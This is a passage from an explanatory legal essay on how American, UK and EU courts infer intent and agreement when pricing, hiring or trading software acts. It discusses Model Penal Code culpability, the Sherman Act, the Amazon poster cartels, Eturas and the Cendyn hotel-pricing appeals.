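# How courts infer purpose from algorithms in price-fixing, discrimination and market manipulation cases

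## Intent, agreement and evidence in law

Many legal wrongs depend on a state of mind. Two shops that charge the same price break no law unless they agreed on it. An employer who turns down an older applicant has not deliberately discriminated unless age was a reason, and cancelling an order is ordinary unless the trader already meant to cancel it when placing it. Courts now have to decide these questions when a computer program set the price, rejected the applicant or placed the order, and nobody wrote an instruction to break the law. So far, judges have mostly applied rules that earlier courts made for people. The rules below are mainly American because most of the cases are.

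### Four grades of intent

American criminal lawyers take much of their vocabulary from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article, the Code has shaped American criminal law most through its culpability provisions, of which section 2.02 is the central one.

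Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts purposely towards a result when causing it is the person's "conscious object". A person acts knowingly when aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. A person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A person acts negligently when they should have noticed such a risk and their failure to notice it is gross.

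Some of the Code's smaller rules matter for software. Proof of a higher grade of culpability satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and where a statute names no grade, recklessness is enough. A conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. This rule is relevant to programs because their instructions are often conditional, such as an instruction to cancel an order if the price moves. For existing facts, though not for future results, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, even if they deliberately avoided checking, unless they actually believe it is false.

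A person can cause a result on purpose even if the result was unlikely. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is unlikely. If the shot kills the target, the assassin still killed on purpose.

The meaning of "intent" varies, though. In the Code, "intentionally" means purposely. English law is wider. Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money may not want to kill the passengers, but knows that they will almost certainly die. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and a jury may treat it as enough for murder. The Code calls roughly the same state of mind knowledge. US federal crimes have no comparable set of written definitions, as Ashton notes, so readers have to check which state of mind the judge means in each judgment.

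### One hotel program, several owners

A hypothetical program sets room rates for a seaside hotel. Every few minutes it reads the hotel's bookings and a nearby rival's published rates, and when the rival cuts its rate, the program matches the cut. The rival finds that discounts win no guests and stops offering them. By the end of the summer, both hotels charge 20% more than in spring. The owner's state of mind could be different while the program, its settings and its logs stayed the same.

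- The owner bought the program in order to cure the rival of discounting. The rise in rates was the point, so she acted with purpose.
- The owner only wanted to save the front desk some work. But the vendor had shown her results from forty similar towns, and rates had risen in every one. She was practically certain that it would happen here, so she acted with knowledge.
- The vendor told the owner that rates had jumped in some towns and that nobody knew why. She shrugged and switched the program on. If the risk was substantial and she had no good reason to run it, she was reckless.
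- The warning was in the manual, which the owner never opened. If any sensible hotelier would have read it, and her failure was bad enough, she was negligent.
- There was no warning, and nobody in the trade had seen such a thing. She has no culpable state of mind at all.

Suppose the town had made it an offence to cause such a rise in room rates. If the offence required purpose, only the owner who wanted the rise would be guilty. If it required knowledge, the owner with the forty towns would be guilty too. If the statute specified no mental state, the Code's default would also cover the reckless owner. The negligent owner would be guilty only if the statute expressly covered negligence. Because the logs don't distinguish between these owners, a prosecutor would need the vendor's slides, the emails and some evidence about the unopened manual.

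### Why courts work from conduct

Courts had to infer intent from indirect evidence long before they dealt with software. In *R v Moloney*, an English murder case from the 1980s that Ashton quotes, the trial judge told the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and look inside. They had to decide what he intended from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. People rarely announce an unlawful purpose, and a defendant's later account is self-interested.

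Courts infer a person's state of mind from indirect evidence. One old way of doing this is to presume that people intend the natural consequences of their acts. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the English courts briefly turned that presumption into something close to a rule, under which a result counted as intended if it was the natural consequence of the act. The law soon returned to the question of what the particular defendant foresaw, because the rule had brought murder too near to manslaughter. In practice, as Ashton observes, the two approaches often lead to the same conclusion, since a denial of foresight gets harder to believe as the result gets more obvious.

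### Agreement between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, forbids every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read those words to require an agreement, which is separate from any grade of intent. The hotel owner who set out to end her rival's discounts has not violated section 1, however plain her purpose, because the rival made no agreement with her.

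The Supreme Court described the necessary state of mind in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Monsanto, a maker of herbicides, had dropped a discount wholesaler after other distributors complained about its prices. The Court held that complaints followed by a termination do not prove an agreement, since distributors complain about cheap rivals all the time and a manufacturer may act on what it hears. A plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action. Spray-Rite had some. A Monsanto manager testified that the company had told price-cutting distributors that they would not get adequate supplies of a new herbicide unless they kept to the suggested price, and that one of them, after pressure through its parent company, gave in. A distributor's newsletter spoke of "the rules of the game". The jury's verdict for Spray-Rite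 stood, with damages of $10.5 million after trebling. (The Court later softened its treatment of resale-price agreements, but it kept this test for finding an agreement.)

The usual evidence of agreement between competitors is parallel conduct, meaning that they behaved alike. Parallel conduct is lawful if each firm decided independently, even while watching the others. In a market with few sellers, a firm may keep its price up simply because it expects rivals to match any cut. In the Supreme Court case *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), subscribers alleged that regional telephone companies had all resisted new entrants and stayed out of each other's territories. The Court found this as consistent with separate self-interest as with conspiracy, and held that the complaint should be dismissed.

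A plaintiff who relies on parallel conduct must therefore add "plus factors", facts that make an agreement a plausible explanation. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), an appeal about hotel pricing software in Atlantic City, the Third Circuit listed three main types: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be against the firm's own interest unless its competitors went along, and traditional evidence of agreement, such as assurances exchanged at a meeting. The first two carry less weight in a market with few sellers, where they may show only that firms are watching one another, so courts there look harder for signs of actual contact or a common plan.

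Competitors can also agree through someone else. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the competitors (the spokes) all deal with a common partner (the hub), which may be a supplier, a customer or, nowadays, a software company. The plaintiff must show an agreement among the spokes, called the rim, and separate contracts with the hub are not enough to show one.

Courts decide separately whether the agreement is unlawful. Under the per se rule, they condemn price-fixing agreements among competitors without requiring proof of their effects. They judge most other restraints under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

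### What a judge decides, and when

*Twombly* is mostly cited for its pleading standard. At the pleading stage, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. In a section 1 case, those facts must plausibly suggest an agreement. "Plausibly" is weaker than "probably". The Supreme Court asked for enough facts to make it reasonable to expect that discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, will produce evidence of an agreement. A bare assertion that the defendants conspired does not count as a fact. The parties in *Twombly* agreed that a complaint would pass if, for example, it alleged that several competitors made a complex and unprecedented change in pricing structure at the very same time, for no discernible reason other than an agreement.

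This stage matters a great deal for claims about software because, before discovery, the plaintiff has usually never seen the code, the training data or the internal emails. The Court also worried that defendants would settle weak claims to avoid the high cost of discovery.

If the claim survives, the defendant can ask for summary judgment after discovery. The judge then looks at evidence instead of allegations and decides whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. The *Monsanto* requirement of evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action applies at this stage. At trial, a jury or a judge decides what happened. A civil plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

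A judge who lets a case proceed at the pleading stage has decided only that the complaint's allegations are plausible. For example, a judge can find that a complaint plausibly describes a price-fixing program before anyone has shown that the program fixed a price.

### Discrimination with and without intent

American discrimination law has two main theories. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended that effect.

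A constitutional case, the Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979), shows most clearly how much intent the first theory requires. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score in the state on one exam but was placed sixth on the list, behind five male veterans. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The legislature obviously knew this, and Feeney's lawyers argued that a consequence so inevitable had to count as intended.

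The Court disagreed. It held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. In the Code's terms, the test requires purpose rather than just knowledge. The aircraft bomber's state of mind, which can support a murder conviction in England, would not establish discrimination under this test. Lower courts have since used the Court's wording for claims under discrimination statutes.

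But foreseeability can still be evidence of intent. In a footnote the Court accepted that inevitable harm to a group can support a strong inference that the decision-maker wanted it, but called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The inference failed in *Feeney* because the state had a legitimate reason for preferring veterans and the law's history supported that explanation. Justice Stevens added that the preference also disadvantaged 1,867,000 men, which he took as evidence that it was not meant to favour men. Justice Marshall, dissenting, would have required the state to prove that sex played no part once the foreseeable effect was so lopsided. His approach would make it much harder for the owner of a screening program to deny intent after seeing its rejection rates. Under the majority's approach, an employer who knows that a program rejects more women, and keeps it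 because it picks good workers, has a defence to disparate treatment.

The same employer might still lose under disparate impact. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power had confined Black employees at a North Carolina plant to its lowest-paid department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment provisions took effect, the company began to require two aptitude tests, as well as a high school diploma, for new hires in any other department. In the state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery that included the same tests.

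The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, and the Supreme Court did not overturn that finding. It noted in the company's favor that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to school. The Court still held the requirements unlawful because the employer could not show that they were related to the jobs. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the work well without a diploma.

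The executive branch is retreating from disparate impact. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reported for Courthouse News Service that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now confines disparate impact to practices that show a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Disparate impact, which has not required proof of intent, would then become another way to infer it. The Education Department has rescinded its own disparate impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule, a key tool used to assess*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing such cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*), and the federal employment regulator has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact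 Guidance*). These decisions do not bind the courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it.

### Market manipulation

In trading cases, intent can be nearly the whole offence. Congress banned spoofing on US futures markets in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Traders constantly cancel orders for good reasons, so an honest order and a spoof can look identical on the exchange's records. The difference is what the trader planned when placing the order. A trader who knows that most of her orders will be cancelled, but would be glad to have any of them filled, is not spoofing. The older American offence of price manipulation also requires intent, in that case to create an artificial price.

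A trading program's code can be useful evidence of intent because it may already have contained the conditions for cancelling an order when the program placed it. A human trader who cancels an order can claim that she changed her mind a second after placing it.

### What the program did, and whose mind counts

Two questions about a program are easily confused: what its behaviour shows about anyone's state of mind (inference), and whose state of mind counts as the defendant's (attribution).

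Suppose the hotel in the example belongs to a company. The logs prove that the program responded to every discount within minutes. An engineer at the vendor understood what this would do to rates, the hotel's revenue manager suspected it, and the directors did not know. Whether the company knew depends on a legal rule about whose knowledge is attributed to it, and on whether the vendor's engineer counts as an outsider. Better logs would not settle either question. If a hotelier instead wrote the program herself and runs it alone, attribution is simple and the dispute is only about what she intended.

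If an owner intends to commit a crime through a program, Ashton treats the program like any other tool, and the owner is guilty. Guilt is harder to establish when the program has learned the harmful conduct without instruction. The law on accessories does not obviously help, because an accessory must assist someone else's crime, and a program cannot commit one. Ashton thinks an aim found in the program might still be evidence of what its owner knew, though it is not the same as the owner's intent. Ashton also proposes definitions of intent for the programs themselves.

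### Written rules and learned behaviour

How much a court can learn about a program's makers from the program depends on how they made it. If the hotel's program follows written rules, someone wrote a line of code telling it to match the rival's cuts, and a court can read that line much as it would read a memo. The line may still be ambiguous, since matching a rival's discount is also ordinary competition, but the court can at least ask the person who wrote it what it was for.

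A learning algorithm gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. Its makers give it an objective function, a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the hotel's revenue over a season. The program tries different rates, records what they earn and shifts towards the ones that earned more. It may end up matching every discount because doing so earned more, even though nobody chose that strategy or wrote it into the code. Its makers specified only that it should maximise revenue, which is a normal aim for any hotel.

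Ashton points out that a court can inspect an algorithm, unlike a human mind, to see what probability it assigned to a given result. This works only if the program makes such forecasts. Some learning programs, called model-free, learn which actions are rewarded without explicitly predicting what those actions will lead to, so there may be no stored forecast to find. The evidence then has to come from the people around the program: who chose the objective, what they saw in testing, and what they did once it was live. An owner might have no reason to expect price matching in May, but read about it in the vendor's report in July and leave the program running through August. That owner then has knowledge of the matching, even though the code has not changed.

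## Software that carried out a human deal: the Amazon poster sellers and Eturas

Intent is easiest to infer when people agree on prices first and then set up software to keep to the agreement. Two of the earliest cases of this kind involved wall posters sold on Amazon. Sellers agreed on prices with competitors by talking and emailing. They then carried out the agreement with repricing software, which automatically changes a seller's prices as other sellers change theirs.

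### Topkins

David Topkins was a director at a California company that sold posters and framed art. In April 2015 prosecutors charged him with price fixing under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The head of the U.S. Department of Justice's Antitrust Division called the case the division's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed at e-commerce (*Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*).

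According to the U.S. Department of Justice's formal charge, the *Information* (2015), the poster firms used commercially available software that collected competitors' prices for a given poster and applied the pricing rules the seller had chosen. From about September 2013, Topkins discussed prices with people at rival firms, and they agreed to fix the prices of certain posters and to adopt particular pricing algorithms so that their prices would change together. Topkins then wrote the code that made his company's software follow the agreement. The sellers kept exchanging prices and sales figures, partly to check that the algorithms were working.

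The code came after the agreement, and Topkins would have been just as guilty if he had typed in every price by hand. Prosecutors quoted none of the conversations in the charge, and they never had to prove them to a jury because he pleaded guilty.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), the government and Topkins put the affected sales at $575,000. The offence carries up to ten years in prison, but under the sentencing guidelines Topkins faced six to twelve months and a fine of $20,000 to $28,750. Topkins agreed to help the government investigate other poster sellers, and the government agreed to recommend the minimum fine, though the judge would decide the sentence.

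### Trod and GB eye

The record of the British poster case is much fuller because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator, obtained the emails. The facts below come from its decision, *Case 50223* (2016), which identifies people by job description instead of name.

GB eye, a poster producer in Sheffield, supplied Trod, an online retailer in Birmingham. In 2010 GB eye began selling on Amazon too, often for less than Trod, and Trod complained. In March 2011 the employee who ran GB eye's online sales tried competing less hard on price, and orders fell from 416 on one Monday to 231 on the next. He and a Trod executive then agreed that neither firm would undercut the other on Amazon's UK site. He told his colleagues that the two firms would "put prices up and share the sales".

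At first he changed prices by hand on about thirty products. GB eye had thousands of listings, so this was slow work, and he had heard about repricing software from the Trod executive. By 14 April GB eye had its own running. The two firms used different products and set them up differently:

- GB eye's software normally looked for the cheapest competitor on a listing and went 25p lower, but never below a minimum that GB eye had chosen for itself. The employee entered Trod's Amazon seller number under a separate rule, rule 55. When Trod was the cheapest seller, the software matched Trod's price and did not undercut it.
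- Trod's software checked competitors' prices every fifteen minutes and undercut them. Trod put GB eye's seller number on an "ignore list", so the software stopped undercutting GB eye.

If Trod charged £3.99 for a poster and nobody was cheaper, GB eye's software would also set its price at £3.99. If a third seller charged £3.75, the software would lower GB eye's price to £3.50, provided that was above GB eye's minimum. GB eye would then be well below Trod without breaking the deal, because the firms' agreement not to undercut each other applied only when no outsider was cheaper. On the day the software went live, the employee reported that GB eye had the same price as Trod on 99% of listings.

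Because Trod's software ignored GB eye, it had nobody to undercut when the two firms were the only sellers of a poster, and Trod's price could end up above the maximum that GB eye had set in its own price-matching software. Trod therefore needed to know that maximum. In June 2011 the Trod executive complained that GB eye's mini posters were too cheap and disclosed that Trod's own maximum was £5.09 with shipping. The GB eye employee pointed out that the recommended retail price was £1.99, but offered to raise his maximum anyway.

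Without the emails, which contained the promises, an investigator with only the two sets of rules would have had evidence of parallel conduct and a good reason to ask questions. Each firm had singled out the other by its seller number, which is suspicious. But price matching is lawful, and a retailer might decide on its own not to provoke an important supplier.

Many of the most damaging emails were about faults. In August 2012 a change at Amazon stopped GB eye's software from reading seller numbers, so rule 55 failed and the software began to undercut Trod. Trod complained, and the next day the GB eye employee wrote back to explain the fault. When the problem continued into October, he set the software to match the lowest price from any seller. He knew this would lose sales to other sellers, but it made undercutting Trod impossible. Meanwhile Trod had taken GB eye off its ignore list, and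 the executive asked to be told when the software was repaired. A firm that sets its prices independently has no reason to apologise to a competitor for undercutting it. The employee later suggested that the gaps in the correspondence were periods when everything was working, which would mean that more reliable software would have left the regulator with less evidence.

The CMA still had to draw some inferences. It never learned what the two men said on the phone, but they had a call arranged for 16:00 on 16 April 2015. At 16:46 someone at Trod sent GB eye's seller number to Trod's software supplier under the subject line "Please put on ignore list", and at 16:59 the GB eye employee thanked Trod for resetting things. The CMA inferred that the firms had found a fault in the arrangement and fixed it.

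GB eye said it had wanted to keep a large customer happy. The CMA accepted that this aim was legitimate but held that it made no difference. Under UK and EU competition law, an agreement can be unlawful because of its "object", which authorities judge from its terms, aims and context. They may also consider what the parties privately wanted, but they don't have to. State of mind did matter for the fine, because the CMA can fine a firm only for an intentional or negligent infringement. An infringement counts as intentional if the firm could not have been unaware that its conduct would restrict competition, which is closer to knowledge than to purpose. The CMA concluded that Trod had acted intentionally or, at the very least, negligently.

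Trod admitted the infringement, and the regulator fined the already insolvent company £163,371, after a 20% discount for settling. GB eye, which had reported the arrangement, paid no fine. The regulator counted the use of software against Trod, reasoning that automation made it harder for either firm to cheat on the deal. Trod's managing director, Daniel Aston, later accepted a five-year ban from running UK companies, according to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* (2016). Trod also pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing poster prices between September 2013 and January 2014, the same months as in the Topkins case, PYMNTS reported.

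### Concerted practices in EU law

In both poster cases, people at competing firms had made promises to each other. In the Lithuanian case *Eturas*, a booking platform sent travel agencies a message and then changed its software. Many of the agencies said they had not agreed to anything.

EU law can reach coordination of this sort more easily than section 1 of the Sherman Act. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements that restrict competition. In the poster case, the CMA relied on the EU court's definition of a concerted practice as coordination between firms, short of an agreement, that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". Firms must decide independently how to behave on the market, and even indirect contact between them can break this rule. An authority must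 show that the firms concerted with one another, that they then behaved accordingly on the market, and that the first led to the second.

### The message and the cap

EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment's account of the facts. The company Eturas licensed an online booking system, E-TURAS, to travel agencies, which used it to sell package holidays on their own websites. The licence gave Eturas no right to change the agencies' prices. Each agency had a mailbox in the system and had to open a message to read it.

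On 25 August 2009, the director of Eturas emailed at least one agency, under the heading "Vote", to ask whether online discounts should come down from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator announced through the internal mailboxes that, in view of the agencies' own proposals and wishes, the system would limit online discounts to 3%. The administrator wrote that the limit would protect commissions and "normalise the conditions of competition". From 14:00, the system would automatically cut any larger discount to 3%. An agency could still give a customer a larger discount, but only with extra technical steps.

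One of the agencies went to the Lithuanian Competition Council. The council established that the message had gone to at least two agencies, and it held thirty agencies liable, along with Eturas. It reasoned that any agency that kept using the system without objecting could assume all the others would also cap their discounts at 3%, so the platform had served the same purpose as a meeting. The fines came to €1.6 million, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ rules that an automatic fee discount cap could amount to a concerted practice*, and the first court to hear the case reduced them because the agencies had been passive.

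The agencies appealed again. Some said they had never received or read the message, since the system brought in very little of their revenue. Others had made no sales through it during the period. The council replied that a careful business reads messages about the tools it uses. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court was uneasy because the main evidence was a presumption that the agencies had read the message or should have done. People accused of breaking competition law are entitled to the presumption of innocence, so the court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance.

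### What the court allowed to be presumed

The council's case relied on inferring that an agency knew of the message because it had been sent, and that the agency took part in a common plan because it knew. The EU court, which ruled in January 2016, treated these two inferences very differently.

The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency was aware of it. Lawrance and Linsner (2017) explain in *Eturas* that an agency had to have actual knowledge of the message, which an authority could prove indirectly from "objective and consistent" signs. The court thus rejected the council's argument about careful businesses, and negligence, in the Model Penal Code's terms, was not enough.

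The CJEU was much more willing to let courts infer participation from awareness. Under *C 74/14 / Judgment*, a national court may presume that an agency that knew of the message took part in a concerted practice. The agency can rebut the presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the cap or reported the cap to the authorities. It can also use other evidence, such as proof that it systematically gave discounts above 3%.

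Suppose the customers of three agencies all saw a 3% discount on the afternoon of 27 August. An employee at the first agency opened the message at 13:00, thought it was a bad idea, and did nothing. That agency is presumed to have taken part despite its private disapproval, because no one else could know of its disapproval and it kept selling under a cap it knew applied to its competitors.

The second agency never opened the message. It is not liable on that evidence, even though its discounts were identical to the first agency's. The authority would need more evidence, such as a reply to the "Vote" email or new adverts for a 3% discount that match the message. Lawrance and Linsner warn that deliberately ignoring such a message might not protect a business.

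The third agency read the message and resisted, which it could do by objecting to the administrator. The court said that a clear and explicit objection would have been enough to count as public distancing, even without an announcement to the whole trade, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Inadvertent collusion in e-commerce* (2016). Alternatively, the agency could say nothing and take the extra technical steps to keep its discounts above 3%. That would counter a different part of the council's case by showing that the agency had not behaved on the market as the plan required. The larger discounts had to be systematic, so an occasional one for a loyal customer would probably not have been enough.

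### Why the cap was not enough

Eturas imposed the technical restriction itself, although the restriction looks like the strongest evidence in the case because it applied to every agency at once and left a record in the software. If the second agency had noticed that its 4% discounts were coming out at 3%, it would have known what had happened to its own prices, but it could reasonably have blamed a fault, or Eturas acting alone and beyond its licence. It could not have learned from its own account that competing agencies had the same limit, or that the limit was meant to spare them all from competing on discounts.

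An agency that read the message knew both of those things. In American conspiracy law, Eturas would be called the hub and the agencies the spokes. The cap by itself showed only what the hub had done to each spoke. The agencies' shared awareness supplied the rim, which is the connection among the spokes. Once an agency was aware, the cap made the plan believable, because the agency could keep its own discounts low without worrying that others would ignore the message.

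Later in 2016 the Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling. Lawrance and Linsner report that it divided the agencies into those that knew of the restriction and did not oppose it, those that knew and opposed it, and those whose knowledge the council had not adequately proved. It held only the first group responsible. The court's task was easier because some agencies had admitted that they knew. Neither court decided what would prove knowledge when an agency admits nothing, though a log of who had opened the message, and when, would have resolved most of that question. Eturas could hardly claim that it did not know of the restriction, since it had sent the message.

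## One hotel pricing program before two appeals courts

In *Eturas*, the agencies that lost had known of a message announcing a common limit on discounts. Two groups of American casino-hotel guests, one in Las Vegas and one in Atlantic City, have tried to show an agreement without such a message. Each group sued hotels that used pricing software from the vendor Cendyn and claimed that the hotels had stopped competing on room rates, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Caesars was a defendant in both cases.

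In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas guests' complaint in an opinion by Judge Bea (2025). In July 2026 the Third Circuit, whose territory includes New Jersey, revived the Atlantic City complaint in *Cornish-Adebiyi*. It was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing past the pleading stage, according to *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. No court has yet tested either group's allegations against evidence. Cendyn and the Las Vegas hotels have consistently denied wrongdoing, PYMNTS reported.

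### What the guests say the program does

The Atlantic City guests call the software Rainmaker, after the company that developed it, which Cendyn bought in 2019. Its main product, GuestRev, recommends rates for individual rooms. As the Third Circuit summarised their allegations, the process has five steps:

1. Each hotel connects the software to its own management system and continuously supplies its current room prices and occupancy, which it does not publish.
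2. The algorithm processes these figures along with the same kind of figures from competing hotels that use the program, and with other data on supply and demand.
3. Several times a day, it generates an "optimal" rate for each hotel.
4. The software uploads that rate to the hotel's system automatically.
5. Staff with special permission can override the rate, but Cendyn expects them to do so only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and it scores each hotel on how often it overrides.

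The guests say that the hotels charge the recommended rate about 90% of the time.

The use of competitors' figures in the second step matters most. Suppose the program recommends $180 for a Saturday in June. If it used only the hotel's own bookings and the rates that rivals advertise, it did what the hotel's staff could do by hand, but faster. If it also used data on rivals' unsold rooms for that Saturday, the hotel is setting its price with information that competitors would normally keep private. The hotel can also expect its rivals to receive advice based on the same pooled data, which may make it less worried about being the only one to charge a high price.

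Better information doesn't always help competitors keep prices high. In a footnote, the Third Circuit cited a 2019 paper by economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts can increase a firm's temptation to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay a lot.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from Cendyn. The Las Vegas guests took it from Cendyn's website and marketing materials, and Bea noted that the record did not contain the actual rate for the Las Vegas hotels. The Atlantic City guests also rely on Cendyn's statements about its clients, though they allege that the figure holds for the hotels they are suing. Even if the average across clients is 90%, an individual hotel could override a third of its rates.

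A high acceptance rate also doesn't show why hotels accept the recommendations. Where rates upload automatically, a hotel may accept one just by doing nothing. A hotel might follow the recommendations because it trusts them or because following them is easy, as Bea pointed out. Even the scoring could have an ordinary purpose, such as finding out which clients distrust the forecasts. If a manager wrote in an email about wanting to cut the rate for a quiet Tuesday but giving up because of the hotel's score, that would be much better evidence that the hotel had committed itself to the program's prices. A court would still have to infer that the hotel had made this commitment to its competitors and not just to Cendyn.

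### Higher rates and emptier rooms

The Atlantic City guests say the conspiracy was under way by 28 June 2018 at the latest. They took their price and occupancy figures from New Jersey's casino regulators. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' collective occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. By 2019, average daily rates had risen by $14.77 at Bally's, the smallest increase, and by $60.46 at the Tropicana, the largest. In 2022, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

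Hard Rock did not fit the pattern of rising rates and falling occupancy. It opened in 2018, so there are no earlier figures to compare. The Third Circuit acknowledged in a footnote that Hard Rock's prices showed no discernible trend during the period and that its occupancy mostly rose, but did not discuss what this meant for the claim. A new hotel may fill up as people discover it, whatever its competitors are doing. Still, Hard Rock allegedly used the same program and joined the same agreement, so its figures make it harder to treat the pattern as a sign of conspiracy.

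Hard Rock's opening may also account for part of the pattern at the other hotels, because a large new competitor would take customers from them and lower their occupancy. If the guests' collective revenue figure includes Hard Rock, then some of the 22% is the income of a hotel that did not exist in 2017. Neither point explains why rates rose at the older hotels, since a new competitor would normally push rates down.

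### From parallel conduct to an agreement

The guests offered the Third Circuit two kinds of parallel conduct. The hotels had all used the same software during the same period, and their prices and occupancy had moved together. The court found the two enough together and did not decide whether either would have been enough alone.

The hotels argued that signing up at different times between 2004 and 2018 did not suggest joint action, and the New Jersey trial judge, Karen Williams, had agreed. They also relied on *Burtch v. Milberg Factors*, in which the Third Circuit had rejected a conspiracy claim against lenders whose decisions were spread over many months. The Third Circuit replied that the lenders in *Burtch* had acted differently from one another, as some had refused a customer credit, some had reduced it and some had increased it. In the Atlantic City case, the relevant conduct was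 the hotels' continuous use of the software during the alleged conspiracy, followed by the sudden movement in prices, because the guests did not claim that the conspiracy began when the hotels bought the software. The court added that software of this kind changes as it receives new data, so collusion could begin years after the first hotel signed up.

This answer deals with the dates but gives up useful evidence. If several competitors had bought the program in the same month, the timing would have suggested a plan. Without that evidence, the guests have to explain why rates rose suddenly only after 2017, when some hotels had already used the program for years. They say that by mid-2018 the hotels together had enough market power, and a strong enough wish to recover years of losses, to make the plan work. That is plausible, but discovery could also reveal a simpler reason for the rise, such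 as a renovation or a change of management at several hotels.

Because parallel conduct is lawful on its own, the court next considered the plus factors, starting with motive. The guests alleged that Atlantic City's casino-hotels had struggled with heavy debts and weak cash flow since the 2008 recession. The market was also concentrated and hard to enter, and customers had few good substitutes. The Third Circuit accepted that sellers in such a market might keep prices up without any agreement.

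It thought casino-hotels were different because their guests also gamble, which gives them more reason than ordinary hotels to cut rates when rooms are empty. In an invented example, a hotel with 100 rooms can sell 90 of them at $100 or, if it alone raises its rate, 80 at $120. An ordinary hotel would choose the higher rate, which brings in $9,600 instead of $9,000. But if each occupied room also brings in $80 from the casino, the total is $16,200 at the lower rate and $16,000 at the higher one, so the hotel would take in less by raising its rate alone. If the other hotels raise their rates too, it might still sell 85 rooms at $120 and take in $17,000. It would then make more than at the lower rate even though its occupancy fell, as occupancy allegedly did in Atlantic City.

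The Third Circuit reasoned in much the same way. The plan would work only if each hotel knew the others would not cut rates to take its guests. This supported an inference of collusion, and the judges wrote that "we can think of no other explanation."

That goes too far, even on the court's account of concentrated markets. In the example, a hotel needs only to expect its rivals to charge $120, whether because they promised to or because it has watched them for years. The result also depends on how much gamblers spend. If each occupied room brought in only $40 from the casino, the hotel would earn $12,800 by raising its rate alone and $12,600 by keeping it low. Figures in the court's footnotes suggest that rooms had become more important to the business. The casino's share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72% in 2017 to 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to about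 19%. Either inflated room rates or an independent decision to earn more from rooms would help produce that shift.

The Las Vegas guests had also complained that the hotels had stopped focusing on filling rooms and now rented fewer rooms at higher prices. Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in this, since firms are supposed to maximise profit, not revenue, but he was assuming that the hotels had no agreement with each other.

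The remaining plus factor was evidence of a traditional conspiracy. The guests alleged that the hotels exchanged private data through the software, met at industry events, knew from publications and events that their competitors were Cendyn clients, and abruptly abandoned their old pricing practices. According to the complaint, each hotel understood that its recommended rates drew on its competitors' private data and that its competitors knew this too. This shared awareness is the alleged rim of the conspiracy. The Atlantic City guests have so far only had to allege it plausibly, whereas the authority in *Eturas* had to prove such awareness.

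They found some support in statements by people at Cendyn. The company allegedly told the hotels that if they all adopted the program, they would gain access to one another's private data through the shared algorithm and achieve much higher prices than each could alone. In a trade publication in May 2020, a former Cendyn vice president urged hotels to avoid "the infamous 'race to the bottom'". Cendyn also allegedly led discussions on how to avoid price wars, with staff from the defendant hotels present.

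These statements are good evidence of what Cendyn wanted. To use them against a hotel, the guests need to show that its managers heard the pitch and went along with it. A sales deck in a manager's inbox or a reply asking whether a nearby competitor had signed up yet would help. The May 2020 article is less useful, because it appeared almost two years after the alleged conspiracy began and a hotel manager may never have read it.

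### Overrides and the secret algorithm

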